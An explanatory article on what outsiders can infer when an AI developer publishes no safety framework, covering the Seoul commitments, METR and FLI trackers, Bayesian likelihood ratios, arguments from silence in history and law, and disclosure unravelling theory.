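# What the absence of a published AI safety policy reveals to outside observers

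## What a published safety policy is, and the ways it can be missing

An AI safety policy is a document in which an organisation that builds or uses artificial intelligence explains how it will manage the dangers of its systems. Some AI companies, governments and armed forces publish one, but others don't, and outsiders then have to decide what to infer from the absence.

Anthropic, an American developer, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and archives such documents, lists eight later versions, up to version 3.4. Mistral, a French developer, promised in May 2024 to publish a comparable document. But when the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, compared nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June 2026, the entry for Mistral read "No Public Safety Framework".

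Mistral nonetheless does some of what such a document would describe. When it previewed its largest model in October 2026, it announced that it was red-teaming the model (deliberately attacking it to find faults) with cybersecurity specialists, vetted partners and state authorities before releasing it for download.

So a published policy and the practice it describes can exist without each other, where practice means whatever an organisation does to manage risk, written down or not. When an outside observer looks for a published policy and finds none, the practice may be missing too, or the organisation may keep it private. The absence may also be almost no evidence either way.

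### What a safety framework contains

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what anyone can currently build. The same general ability that lets these models write software or answer biology questions could also help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid. A developer's safety framework is its published account of how it will test for severe risks like these, at what thresholds it will act, and what it will then do. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares all twelve.

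OpenAI's approach to biological weapons illustrates the reasoning. The company starts with a threat model, a plausible route from the AI model to the harm, and uses it to set capability thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could carry out the whole process without a human once connected to the right equipment. Testers then run evaluations to determine which threshold, if any, the model has reached. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it also requires them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

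Security safeguards protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission. Deployment safeguards cover who gets access and which requests the model refuses. If the safeguards fall short, the developer is supposed to halt. Meta, for instance, wrote that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk. Frameworks also cover governance, meaning who makes these decisions. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, though the Future of Life Institute recommends that the company remove its leadership's power to override the group.

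METR sorted the contents into nine elements and counted how many of the twelve frameworks include each.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | To name the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards | 9 |
| Weight security | To protect the model's weights from theft | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | To prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 12 |
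| Halting deployment | To hold back a model if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Halting development | To stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full elicitation | To test in a way that does not understate the model's abilities | 7 |
| Timing of evaluations | To test at stated points, such as before release | 9 |
| Accountability | To set up internal or outside oversight | 12 |
| Updating | To revise the document from time to time | 12 |

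Full elicitation is the rarest element, and the thresholds depend on it. If testers try only half-heartedly to draw out a dangerous ability and fail, they still do not know whether the model has it.

The documents also differ more than their shared label suggests. Naver, Cohere and Nvidia set no capability thresholds, and Cohere concentrates on risks to its business customers, such as insecure code and unlawful discrimination. xAI's first version, which METR listed as a draft in March 2025, described thresholds and procedures that "could be used"; the later version described ones that xAI "may utilize". A company can therefore count as having a framework while committing to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) concluded that vague commitments make it hard to determine whether a company has kept them.

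### What the companies promised in Seoul

Most of the twelve frameworks appeared after a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Anthropic, Mistral, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, and four more joined later. The UK government published the official version as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, holds the full text under the same title (2024).

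The signatories promised to develop their models responsibly and to show how they had done so by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025. Eight numbered paragraphs list their commitments. They agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training (I). They agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples (II). They also agreed to describe their safeguards (III) and the steps they will follow if a model crosses a threshold, which in extreme cases means not developing or deploying it at all (IV). Finally, they promised to keep improving these methods (V) and to assign people and resources to the work (VI).

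The last two paragraphs concern outsiders. Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they implement the earlier commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share what they cannot publish with trusted actors, including their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain what part, if any, governments, academics and the public play in checking the companies.

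The exception applies only to the duty to be open about implementation. The promise to publish a framework is in the opening paragraph and has no exception. On a plain reading, a signatory may leave sensitive details out of its framework but must still publish one.

A signatory could find a better excuse in the definitions. The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the text defines as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That bar rises with every new generation of models, so a signatory that has fallen behind could argue that it no longer builds anything the commitments cover. An outsider would struggle to disprove this.

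### Ways for a policy to be missing

Some companies have never written a safety framework, while others may have one that their staff follow but that they haven't published. The two situations look the same from outside. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, because companies control what they disclose, the researchers behind its index have difficulty telling poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation. An F from the institute is therefore weak evidence about the internal practices of a company that discloses little, since the lack of disclosure contributed to the grade.

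The institute found no published framework from two Chinese developers, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Alibaba Cloud. It did credit Z.ai with some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents, and it described a two-layered safety strategy at Alibaba, divided between the team that builds its Qwen models and the company's security team. Work on that scale usually involves something in writing, but outsiders cannot tell whether either company has an internal document with thresholds and conditions for halting. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

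A company may also give its policy only to a regulator. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a part on severe risks, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its signatories give the EU's AI Office a "safety and security framework". A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, treated this as the same type of document as the companies' own frameworks. According to METR (2025), the Code's requirements include a high-level description of the measures a company has implemented and those it plans. The encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Mistral as a signatory. The AI Office may therefore hold a Mistral framework that the public has never seen. This is only a possibility, but it means an observer cannot infer from the lack of a published policy that Mistral has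 not written one.

Mistral's document is also overdue. At the close of the Seoul summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* repeated the deadline, stating that leading developers that had not yet published frameworks would do so before the summit in France. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes Mistral, Zhipu AI, Inflection AI and three others as signatories that had still not published. A signatory that missed the deadline at least knew what outsiders expected of it, whereas outsiders can't be sure of that for a company that never signed.

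Publishing something does not always fulfill the promise, either. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, reports that a watchdog group compared the signatories' conduct with the text of the promise and found that most, including Meta and xAI, had missed at least part of it. Both companies were on METR's list of companies with published policies by the following month.

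A missing commitment is hardest to notice when a company withdraws it but keeps the document that contained it. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Anthropic made the change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. All four companies still have a framework, in most respects a fuller one than before, so an observer who checks only whether a framework is published would see no change. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the changes to mean that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place. The Seoul text allows signatories to change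 their approach if they publicly explain why. To catch such changes, observers have to compare versions line by line, which is possible only if someone has kept the old ones.

Lastly, the document may exist under a name the observer did not search for. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Magic an AGI Readiness Policy and Nvidia a Frontier AI Risk Assessment. Anthropic's policy is also split between two documents, so an observer who reads only one will miss part of it. The Responsible Scaling Policy deals with the most extreme risks, while the Frontier Compliance Framework defines the harms it covers by figures such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident.

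Deciding what counts as a published safety policy takes judgement, and METR's own descriptions have varied. In a March 2025 footnote, METR mentioned IBM and Samsung as having published "similar documents" in response to the Seoul commitments. On its running list, however, METR says IBM summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and describes Samsung's document as a framework for on-device AI, the small models that run on a phone.

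An observer who checks the wrong list can also wrongly conclude that Chinese developers have committed to nothing. Only one Chinese frontier company signed in Seoul at first. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, says this was not necessarily due to a lack of interest, and adds that the creators of the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have since signed a separate set of safety commitments drawn up by a research institute under China's industry ministry. They promise, among other things, to define baselines for safety risks and to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse frontier systems. A joint pledge is still much less than a company's own framework, and the Future of Life Institute counts it only as background.

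### A missing policy and a missing test report

A safety framework sets standing rules for all of a developer's future models. When a developer releases a model, it may also publish a report, often called a system card, with the results of the tests it ran on that model. People regularly confuse the two, but an observer can infer little about one from the absence of the other.

For example, Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in late October 2026 and reported that the model refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests on average, across prompts from three public test sets. The result covers only one model, but it and the red-teaming show that Mistral does some safety testing despite the missing framework. However, a refusal rate doesn't establish which result would have stopped Mistral from releasing the weights. That rule would belong in a framework, and it matters more for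 a company like Mistral than for most because nobody can recall weights once other people have downloaded them.

When the news agency AFP asked Mistral about its last place in the index, the company replied that the report's framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to eNCA's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*. The objection has some merit, since protecting weights from theft makes little sense for a developer that gives them away. But it does not apply to thresholds or conditions for halting, and Meta wrote a framework that covers both open and closed releases.

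The opposite gap occurs when a developer has a framework but releases a model without a report. Observers then know the company's rules but cannot check whether it followed them. Anthropic narrows this gap by publishing a risk report every three to six months, separate from any release. In it, the company explains how it decided whether to continue development and deployment.

### Who has to judge

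Observers want different things from these documents. A government has to decide whether voluntary promises are enough or whether it should legislate and inspect, and it can sometimes demand papers that others never see. An armed force must choose which developers to buy from and guess how carefully a foreign military tests its own AI, usually without any power to ask. A business customer wants to know whether one product will behave in one setting. A company-wide policy is only indirect evidence of that, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions buyers that the index scores do not certify how safely an individual model performs. Members of the public have no inspectors or contracts, so they rely almost entirely on the published record.

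Rival developers perhaps have the most direct use for the answer. Several leading companies have now made their willingness to pause conditional on what competitors do, so each must judge how the others manage risk, including those that have published no safety policy.

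## When silence counts as evidence

An observer who looks for a safety policy and finds none has learned something only if silence is more common among organisations without the practice than among organisations with it. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common it is:

likelihood ratio = P(silence | no practice) ÷ P(silence | practice)

If an organisation is equally likely to stay silent about a safety practice whether or not it has one, its silence is not evidence either way, and an observer should ignore it.

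Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the observer multiplies the odds that the practice is missing by the ratio of two rates of silence, the rate among organisations without the practice divided by the rate among those with it. Suppose the observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the organisation has the practice, and that 90% of organisations without it stay silent, compared with 30% of those with it. The ratio is 3, so the odds become 3 to 1 that the practice is missing, and the chance that it exists falls to 25%. A count of organisations gives the same answer. If 100 organisations have the practice and 100 don't, 30 of the first group and 90 of the second publish nothing, so 30 of the 120 silent organisations, or 25%, have the practice.

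Now suppose 90% of careful organisations and 98% of careless ones are silent. The ratio drops to about 1.09, and the chance that a silent organisation is careful falls only to about 48%. The 98% is misleading on its own because nearly every careful organisation is silent too.

The table also includes an industry where publishing a safety policy has become customary, so most careless organisations publish one too. Every row starts from a 50% chance that the organisation has safety practices in place.

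| How the industry behaves | Careful organisations that stay silent | Careless organisations that stay silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of practice after silence | Chance of practice after publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful organisations usually publish | 30% | 90% | 3 | 25% | 88% |
| Hardly anyone publishes | 90% | 98% | 1.09 | 48% | 83% |
| Almost everyone careful publishes, and so do most of the careless | 5% | 40% | 8 | 11% | 61% |

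When hardly any developers publish a safety policy, observers learn almost nothing from one developer's silence but a lot from a published policy. When publishing is customary, the reverse is true. A missing framework therefore probably meant less in 2023, when few developers had one, than it did after twelve had published theirs.

The percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, and the result also depends on the observer's starting belief. With a ratio of 3, an observer who was 90% confident in an organisation beforehand is still 75% confident after finding no published policy, while one who began at 20% ends at about 8%. Observers who agree on the ratio can therefore still disagree about the organisation.

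### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

If finding a policy would raise the observer's estimate that the practice exists, failing to find one must lower it, because the estimate before the search is an average of the two possible estimates after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the industry where hardly anyone publishes, for example, the observer starts at 50%. The estimate falls to 48% for the 188 of 200 organisations that are silent and rises to 83% for the 12 that publish, and the weighted average is still 50%. The maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Wallach (2019), in *Inference from absence*, credits the astronomer Carl Sagan with popularising, is therefore false if taken literally. People also routinely ignore it in ordinary life, for instance when they conclude that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction because inspectors found none.

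The philosopher Elliott Sober applied this kind of analysis to fossils. A fossil halfway in form between two living species would support the idea that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must count against that idea. But it counts very little, because most creatures never become fossils and palaeontologists find few of those that do. Sober concluded that the inference is valid in principle but usually very weak. The maxim therefore still has some use as a warning that such evidence is often weak.

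Wallach took Sober's model to archaeology, where the inference is often much stronger. Let *p* be the chance that a site contains traces from a period when people did live there, and *q* the chance that it contains stray traces even though nobody did. Let *α* be the chance that the archaeologists find a trace if there is one. The likelihood ratio for finding nothing is then

(1 − *αq*) ÷ (1 − *αp*)

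This example uses a *p* of 1, since settled people leave a lot of rubbish, and a *q* of 0.1. If the chance of detection is 0.1, as it might be for a rare fossil, the ratio is 1.1. If it is 0.2, as for a team walking over the surface, the ratio is about 1.2. If it is 0.8, as for a careful excavation, the ratio is 4.6.

Palaeontologists thought that coelacanths, a group of ancient fishes, had died out 66 million years ago because the fossils stop there, but living ones turned up in the twentieth century. By contrast, when the archaeologist Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, the presumed site of the biblical city of Ai, in the 1930s, she found remains from earlier and later periods but almost none from the centuries when the conquest described in the Book of Joshua would have taken place. Many scholars concluded that the conquest had not happened. A larger excavation thirty years later found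 the same gap.

The model applies to AI policies with little change. Let *p* be the chance that a careful organisation publishes, *q* the chance that a careless one does, and *α* the chance that the observer finds a policy that exists. With *p* at 0.7, *q* at 0.1 and a perfect search, the observer is 3 times as likely to find nothing if the organisation is careless as if it is careful. If *α* is only 0.5, perhaps because the observer searches only in English or under the wrong title, that ratio drops to about 1.5 and the chance that the organisation is careful is 41% instead of 25%. Finding nothing is therefore much weaker evidence when the search is poor. Wallach also warns archaeologists that generalising from one excavated patch to the whole site needs its own support, and the same is true of generalising from one company website.

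Wallach also reports a different objection to Sober's account, from the philosopher Michael Strevens. Strevens holds that absence of evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence, because the probabilities depend on background assumptions that scientists judge differently. This objection largely doesn't apply to a systematic excavation, since archaeologists agree that settlements leave plenty behind. It does apply to AI policy, because outsiders can't readily identify the careful developers that stay silent, and so can't measure how often careful developers do. One reasonable observer may guess 30% and another 90%. They should at least state their guesses, because their real disagreement is about that number.

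In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the idea that absence counts as evidence only when researchers strongly expected to find something. Scientists who study the deep past rarely have such expectations, yet they regularly appeal to absence. Brewer's explanation is pragmatic, which is that the appeal helps them investigate related assumptions. This fits fairly well when a company's silence is only weak evidence. The lack of a published framework might lower an observer's estimate only from 50% to 48%. It would still be a good reason to ask whether the company has given one to a regulator, or who inside the company can stop a release, though the usefulness of those questions wouldn't justify lowering the estimate further.

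### The historians' argument from silence

In an argument from silence, historians infer that an event did not happen because no surviving source mentions it. This assumes that we would have heard of the event if it had happened. That assumption holds only if a writer would have known of the event and recorded it, and the record would have reached us.

A systematic register can meet these conditions. The *Notitia Dignitatum*, a late Roman list of offices, covered the provinces of the empire, so a province missing from it probably did not exist at the time. The argument is much weaker for abuses by officials. Peasants seldom wrote down what officials did to them, and the authorities could suppress complaints, so an archive without complaints is poor evidence of good government. An AI developer is more like the officials than the compiler of the register, since it has considerable control over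 what outsiders can read about it.

The philosopher Timothy McGrew proposed a way to calculate how strongly silence about an event suggests that it never happened, which Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, applies to a Victorian dispute about the Gospels. McGrew multiplies three probabilities: that the author would have noticed the event if it happened, that the author would have recorded it if they noticed it, and that the record would have survived and come to historians' attention. The product is roughly the chance that we would have a mention of a real event, though strictly it is a minimum, since a mention might reach us by another route. If each probability is 0.9, the product is 0.73, and silence raises the chance that the event never happened from 50% to 79%. If each is 0.67, the product is 0.30, and the chance stays below 60%. Both figures assume that the sources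 would almost certainly be silent if the event never happened.

Even if each of the three steps has a two-in-three probability, the product is only about 30 percent, and it can never be higher than the probability of the least likely step.

In the dispute that Milstead discusses, the critic Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius wrote about Papias and never mentioned that he knew them. J. B. Lightfoot, who opposed Cassels, pointed out that this argument stacks one silence on another. Even if Papias knew the Gospels, we would have a record of it only if he wrote about them, his text survived until Eusebius's time, Eusebius read it, noticed the fact and recorded it, and Eusebius's own text survived. If each of these six steps has a probability of 0.95, the silence raises the chance that Cassels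 was right from 50% to 79%. At 0.6 each, it raises that chance only to about 51%.

Anyone who treats a company's absence from a tracker or index as evidence that it has no policy, without searching for the policy itself, is also making several assumptions. They assume that the company would have written down and published any policy it had, and that the tracker's compilers would have found it, decided that it counts, and kept their list up to date. METR has changed its descriptions of what IBM and Samsung published, which shows that a tracker's contents depend partly on its compilers' judgement.

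McGrew's questions also apply to an AI developer. Suppose that when a developer has a safety practice, there is a 95% chance that its head office knows about it, and a 90% chance that it would then have written the practice up as a policy. If careful developers publish such policies 90% of the time, an outsider has about a 77% chance of seeing one. If they publish 30% of the time, the chance is about 26%. Suppose also that the practice is as likely to exist as not, and that a developer without it never publishes. Silence then raises the chance that the practice is missing to 81% where publishing is usual but only to 57% where it isn't, even though the developer could be equally well run in both cases.

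The last link, however, works differently for companies than for manuscripts. Fire and damp destroy manuscripts regardless of their contents, but a company may decide whether to publish a framework based on what it contains. It may withhold one that is embarrassingly thin or that reveals too much about security, and an observer can't tell which from the silence alone. To estimate the probability of publication, the observer has to understand the company's motives, including strategic ones.

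### What a court requires of a missing record

Rule 803(7) of the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers a closely related problem. It lets a party use the absence of an entry from an organisation's records to prove that something did not happen or does not exist. The organisation must have regularly kept a record for matters of that kind, and the rule does not apply if the opposing party shows that the source or other circumstances make the records untrustworthy.

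The legal treatise *Absence Of Business Records* gives the example of a stolen rental car. To prove the theft, the prosecution must show that no legitimate customer had the car at the time. A witness may testify that a search of the company's computer turned up no rental, which counts as evidence because the company records every rental. The UNC School of Government's *Absence of Records [Rule 803(7)]* describes a pension case, *Colin v. Marconi*, in which the defendants could not find requests that a claimant said they had received. The court accepted this as evidence that nobody had made the requests, because the defendants regularly kept such correspondence.

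An argument from silence fails without a regular practice of keeping records. In the forgery case *People v. Trombino*, a California court called testimony about an unsuccessful search "meaningless" unless there was evidence that the record would have existed. In likelihood-ratio terms, the court wanted a reason to think that P(silence | the transaction happened) was low.

The absence of a voluntary AI safety policy usually falls short of the rule's standard. Many developers have never published one, so outsiders can't show that a careful company has broken a regular habit of publishing. The signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments come closer because they promised to publish by a certain date, but a promise is not a record of regular publication. The evidence is also weaker because outsiders see only what a developer has released, whereas in the rental case someone searched the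 company's own files.

The companion rule on public records, Rule 803(10), requires testimony or a certification that "a diligent search" failed to turn up the record. Observers of AI companies would do well to keep a similar record of where they looked, in which languages and on what date. Satisfying either rule only allows a party to present the absence as evidence, and the judge or jury still decides how much weight it deserves.

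### Several silences from one organisation

Suppose a developer has published no safety framework, test results, security policy or incident reports, and has also ignored a questionnaire. An observer can multiply the likelihood ratios of these five silences only if the five are independent. If they are, and each has a ratio of 3 against the developer having the practice, the combined ratio is 3 to the fifth power, or 243. Starting from even odds, the chance that the developer has the practice would fall to 0.4%.

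The silences are independent only if, among careful organisations and separately among careless ones, silence on one subject does not make silence on the others more likely. This condition fails for a secretive organisation, whose lawyers or founder may have made a single decision to tell outsiders nothing. That decision would explain all five silences.

We can work out the size of the error with an example. Suppose there are 100 careful organisations and 100 careless ones, and 20 in each group never publish anything. The other 80 in each group are open, but on any one subject an eighth of the careful ones (10) and seven eighths of the careless ones (70) are silent. In total, 30 careful organisations and 90 careless ones are silent on that subject, so the ratio is 3, as before.

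After five silences, almost no open careful organisations are left, because each silence leaves only an eighth of them. All 20 secretive careful organisations remain, along with 20 secretive careless ones and about 41 open careless ones. Careful organisations therefore make up 20 of the remaining 81, or about 25%, the same share as after one silence. The calculation that assumed independence was wrong by a factor of about 60.

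A second silence slightly lowers the chance that the organisation has safety practices, to 21%, but later ones raise it again. Each further silence makes it more likely that the organisation publishes nothing on principle, and in this example secrecy is equally common among careful and careless organisations. If careless organisations were more often secretive, secrecy would be evidence of carelessness, but the observer should still count it only once. Alibaba, for instance, has published no framework and did not answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire, and a single decision about dealing with outsiders could explain both.

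Silence matters more when an organisation that usually publishes says nothing on a single subject. *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus* (Duncan, 2012) discusses the best-known example, the dog in Arthur Conan Doyle's story "Silver Blaze". The dog does not bark when someone takes a racehorse from its stable at night, and Sherlock Holmes infers that the dog knew the visitor. The inference works only because the dog would have barked at a stranger. Among the open organisations in the example above, 70 careless ones and 10 careful ones are silent on one subject, a ratio of 7, so the chance that a silent organisation is careful falls to 12.5%. An observer should therefore look at what else an organisation publishes before deciding what a missing policy means.

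### How sure an observer has to be

A probability doesn't tell an observer what to do. That depends on the cost of being wrong in each direction. Let C_false be the cost of wrongly assuming that the practice is absent, and C_missed the cost of missing a real absence. If the probability of absence is *P*, then acting as if the practice is missing has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) × C_false, while acting as if it exists has an expected cost of *P* × C_missed. The observer should act as if the practice is missing when the first amount is smaller, which happens when

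*P* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If missing a real absence is nine times as bad, it is 10%.

Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. A table in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* lists the harm of an undetected disease as 95 and the harm of an unneeded intervention as 5. A patient whose disease is detected and treated still suffers a harm of 15, so missing the disease is only 80 worse than catching it. The risk threshold for treatment is therefore 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%, rather than the 5% that the full 95 would give. C_missed should likewise include only the harm that acting would have prevented.

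A regulator might consider leaving a careless developer alone nine times as bad as making a needless inspection. It should then inspect any developer with more than a 10% chance of being careless. Where hardly anyone publishes a safety policy, silence raises that chance only from 50% to 52%, while a published policy would lower it to 17%. All of these figures are above 10%, so the regulator should inspect every developer, whether or not it has published a policy.

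If wrongly suspending a careful developer's product does 36 units of harm, the threshold for suspension is 36/45, or 80%. Even in the industry where careful organisations usually publish, silence raises the chance of absence only to 75%, so the regulator should inspect first and consider suspension once it knows more. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) includes the same option for doctors by setting two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and orders a test in between.

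Assuming the worst about a military rival's practice is not always the cautious choice. Suppose an armed force must guess whether a rival properly tests its AI-controlled weapons. Armed forces have strategic reasons to keep such things quiet, so silence is common either way. It seems fair to guess that 90% of forces that test properly stay silent, as do 98% of those that don't. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the rival's silence raises the chance that the testing is missing from 50% to 52%.

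One decision is whether to prepare for accidents, for example by setting up a hotline and allowing extra time before answering an apparent attack. If needless preparation does 1 unit of harm and being caught unprepared does 4, the threshold for preparing is 20%. The 52% estimate is above that, so the force should prepare. Its planners may also want to count on the rival's untested weapons breaking down in battle. Doing so might cause 9 units of harm if the weapons work, while passing up a real advantage would cause 1. The threshold for relying on a breakdown is therefore 90%, and 52% is far below it.

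## Why a careful developer would be expected to publish

How much an observer learns from silence depends on how often careful organisations stay silent. Outsiders can't measure this directly, but an argument from economics, known as unravelling, implies that under certain conditions careful organisations almost never stay silent, because silence makes them look worse than they are.

Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered a market where buyers cannot tell good products from bad and pay a price based on the average. Sellers of better products lose out and may leave. Viscusi found that if they can have their quality certified instead, certification "unravels from the top down". Hart and Grossman (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the idea to company takeovers. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and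 Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, generalised their result to a seller with no competitors. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who chooses which facts to show a buyer.

### How silence unravels

Suppose every developer's safety practice has a score from 0 to 100, and developers are spread evenly along the scale. Each one knows its own score and can either prove it, without expense or effort, or say nothing. Outsiders know only how the scores are spread.

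If nobody publishes, an outsider's best estimate for any developer is 50. A developer with a score of 80 loses 30 points by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. The developers still silent all score between 0 and 50, so outsiders lower their estimate to 25. Developers between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing, which lowers the estimate to 12.5, and then those between 12.5 and 25 publish too. After *n* steps, only developers below 100/2ⁿ are still silent, and outsiders estimate their score at half that cutoff. The cutoff falls below 1 after seven steps. The process stops only at 0, where publishing makes no difference to a developer's estimated score.

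These steps need not take any time, because a developer with a score of 30 can work through the whole sequence in advance and publish on the first day. Real safety frameworks appeared one after another, but most followed the promise made in Seoul, so their order is poor evidence of unravelling.

Grossman gives the example of a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely, but may not lie. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could truthfully have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who reads "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". Buyers therefore assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, an attitude that Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

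Grossman thought the result fairly obvious where many sellers compete, but remarkable for a seller with no rivals. Buyers need only ask what the silent seller would have done with a better product, so they don't have to compare it with other sellers. The argument could therefore apply to a single defence ministry as well as to an industry with many competitors.

### What the argument takes for granted

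Silence suggests low quality only if the sender knows its own quality and the audience knows that it does. If buyers suspected that a seller had never counted the apples in a box, a missing label would have an innocent explanation. An AI developer knows whether it has a safety framework, but it may be much less sure how dangerous its models are, especially if its tests don't draw out their full abilities.

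Disclosure also has to have no downside for the sender and be truthful. Posting a document online costs almost nothing, but its contents may help rivals or attackers, and economists have built models in which good senders stay silent for such reasons. Grossman and Milgrom both let the sender be vague but never lie. Milgrom suggests that a product demonstration or a truth-in-advertising law could enforce this.

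The argument requires every sender to want the audience to think better of it, whatever its true quality. This is plausible for a company selling to cautious customers, but less obviously true of an armed force, which may want a rival to overestimate its recklessness.

Finally, the audience must be sceptical of silence and ready to act on what it reads. Milgrom describes a stalemate in which the buyer ignores everything the salesman reports and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. Neither can gain by changing alone. Milgrom sets this outcome aside, arguing that a buyer who did receive a precise report would act on it. That seems right for someone buying apples, but a developer might reasonably doubt that its customers will read a long document about biological weapons.

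### Secret numbers in a laboratory

Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, built a game in which disclosure was free and nobody could lie, to see whether people would reason as the theory requires. They recruited 324 people, most of them undergraduates, to play 45 rounds at a Harvard Business School laboratory. In each round a computer paired a sender with a receiver and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The sender saw the number and either reported it or left the receiver's screen blank. The receiver then guessed the number, in half steps, and the two earned

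receiver: 110 − 20 × |number − guess|^1.4

sender: 110 − 20 × |5 − guess|^1.4

Receivers wanted to guess accurately, while senders wanted them to guess high whatever the true number was. In theory, every sender with a number of 2 or higher should report it, and a receiver who sees a blank screen should guess 1.

The researchers ran three versions of the game. In the first two, players learned nothing between rounds; they kept one role throughout in one version and changed roles at random in the other. In the third, roles also changed, but both players learned the number and the guess after each round.

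| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average number behind a blank screen | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
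| Average guess at a blank screen | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |

Senders with high numbers behaved much as the theory predicts, but more than half of those with a 2 did not disclose it. Withholding it was profitable because receivers guessed too high. If a receiver guessed 2.5 instead of 2, the sender's earnings rose from about 17 units to 38.

If receivers had learned nothing from a sender's silence, their best guess would have been 3, the average of all the numbers. They guessed lower than that, but not low enough. Their mistakes were about as large when the stakes were ten times higher, and showing players how often everyone in their session had reported each number made no significant difference. Even players who were shrewd about hiding numbers as senders were often naive when they had to guess a hidden number themselves.

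The counts behind the table also show how strong silence was as evidence. In the fixed-role version, receivers faced a blank screen 884 times. The hidden number was a 1 in 49% of cases, a 2 in 35%, and a 3 or more in 16%. Senders with a 1 were about four times as likely to stay silent as all other senders taken together. Silence was therefore fairly good evidence of a 1, but an observer who assumed every silent sender had a 1, the worst number, would have been wrong about half the time.

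Feedback made the biggest difference. In the last 15 rounds of the version with feedback, receivers guessed 1.50 on average when the true average was 1.46, so they had almost stopped overrating silence. In the fixed-role version without feedback, they still guessed 2.18 on average when the true average was 1.59. Outsiders who judge AI developers get very little feedback of this kind. If a developer keeps its practice private, outsiders may never learn how good it was, or may learn only after a leak or an accident.

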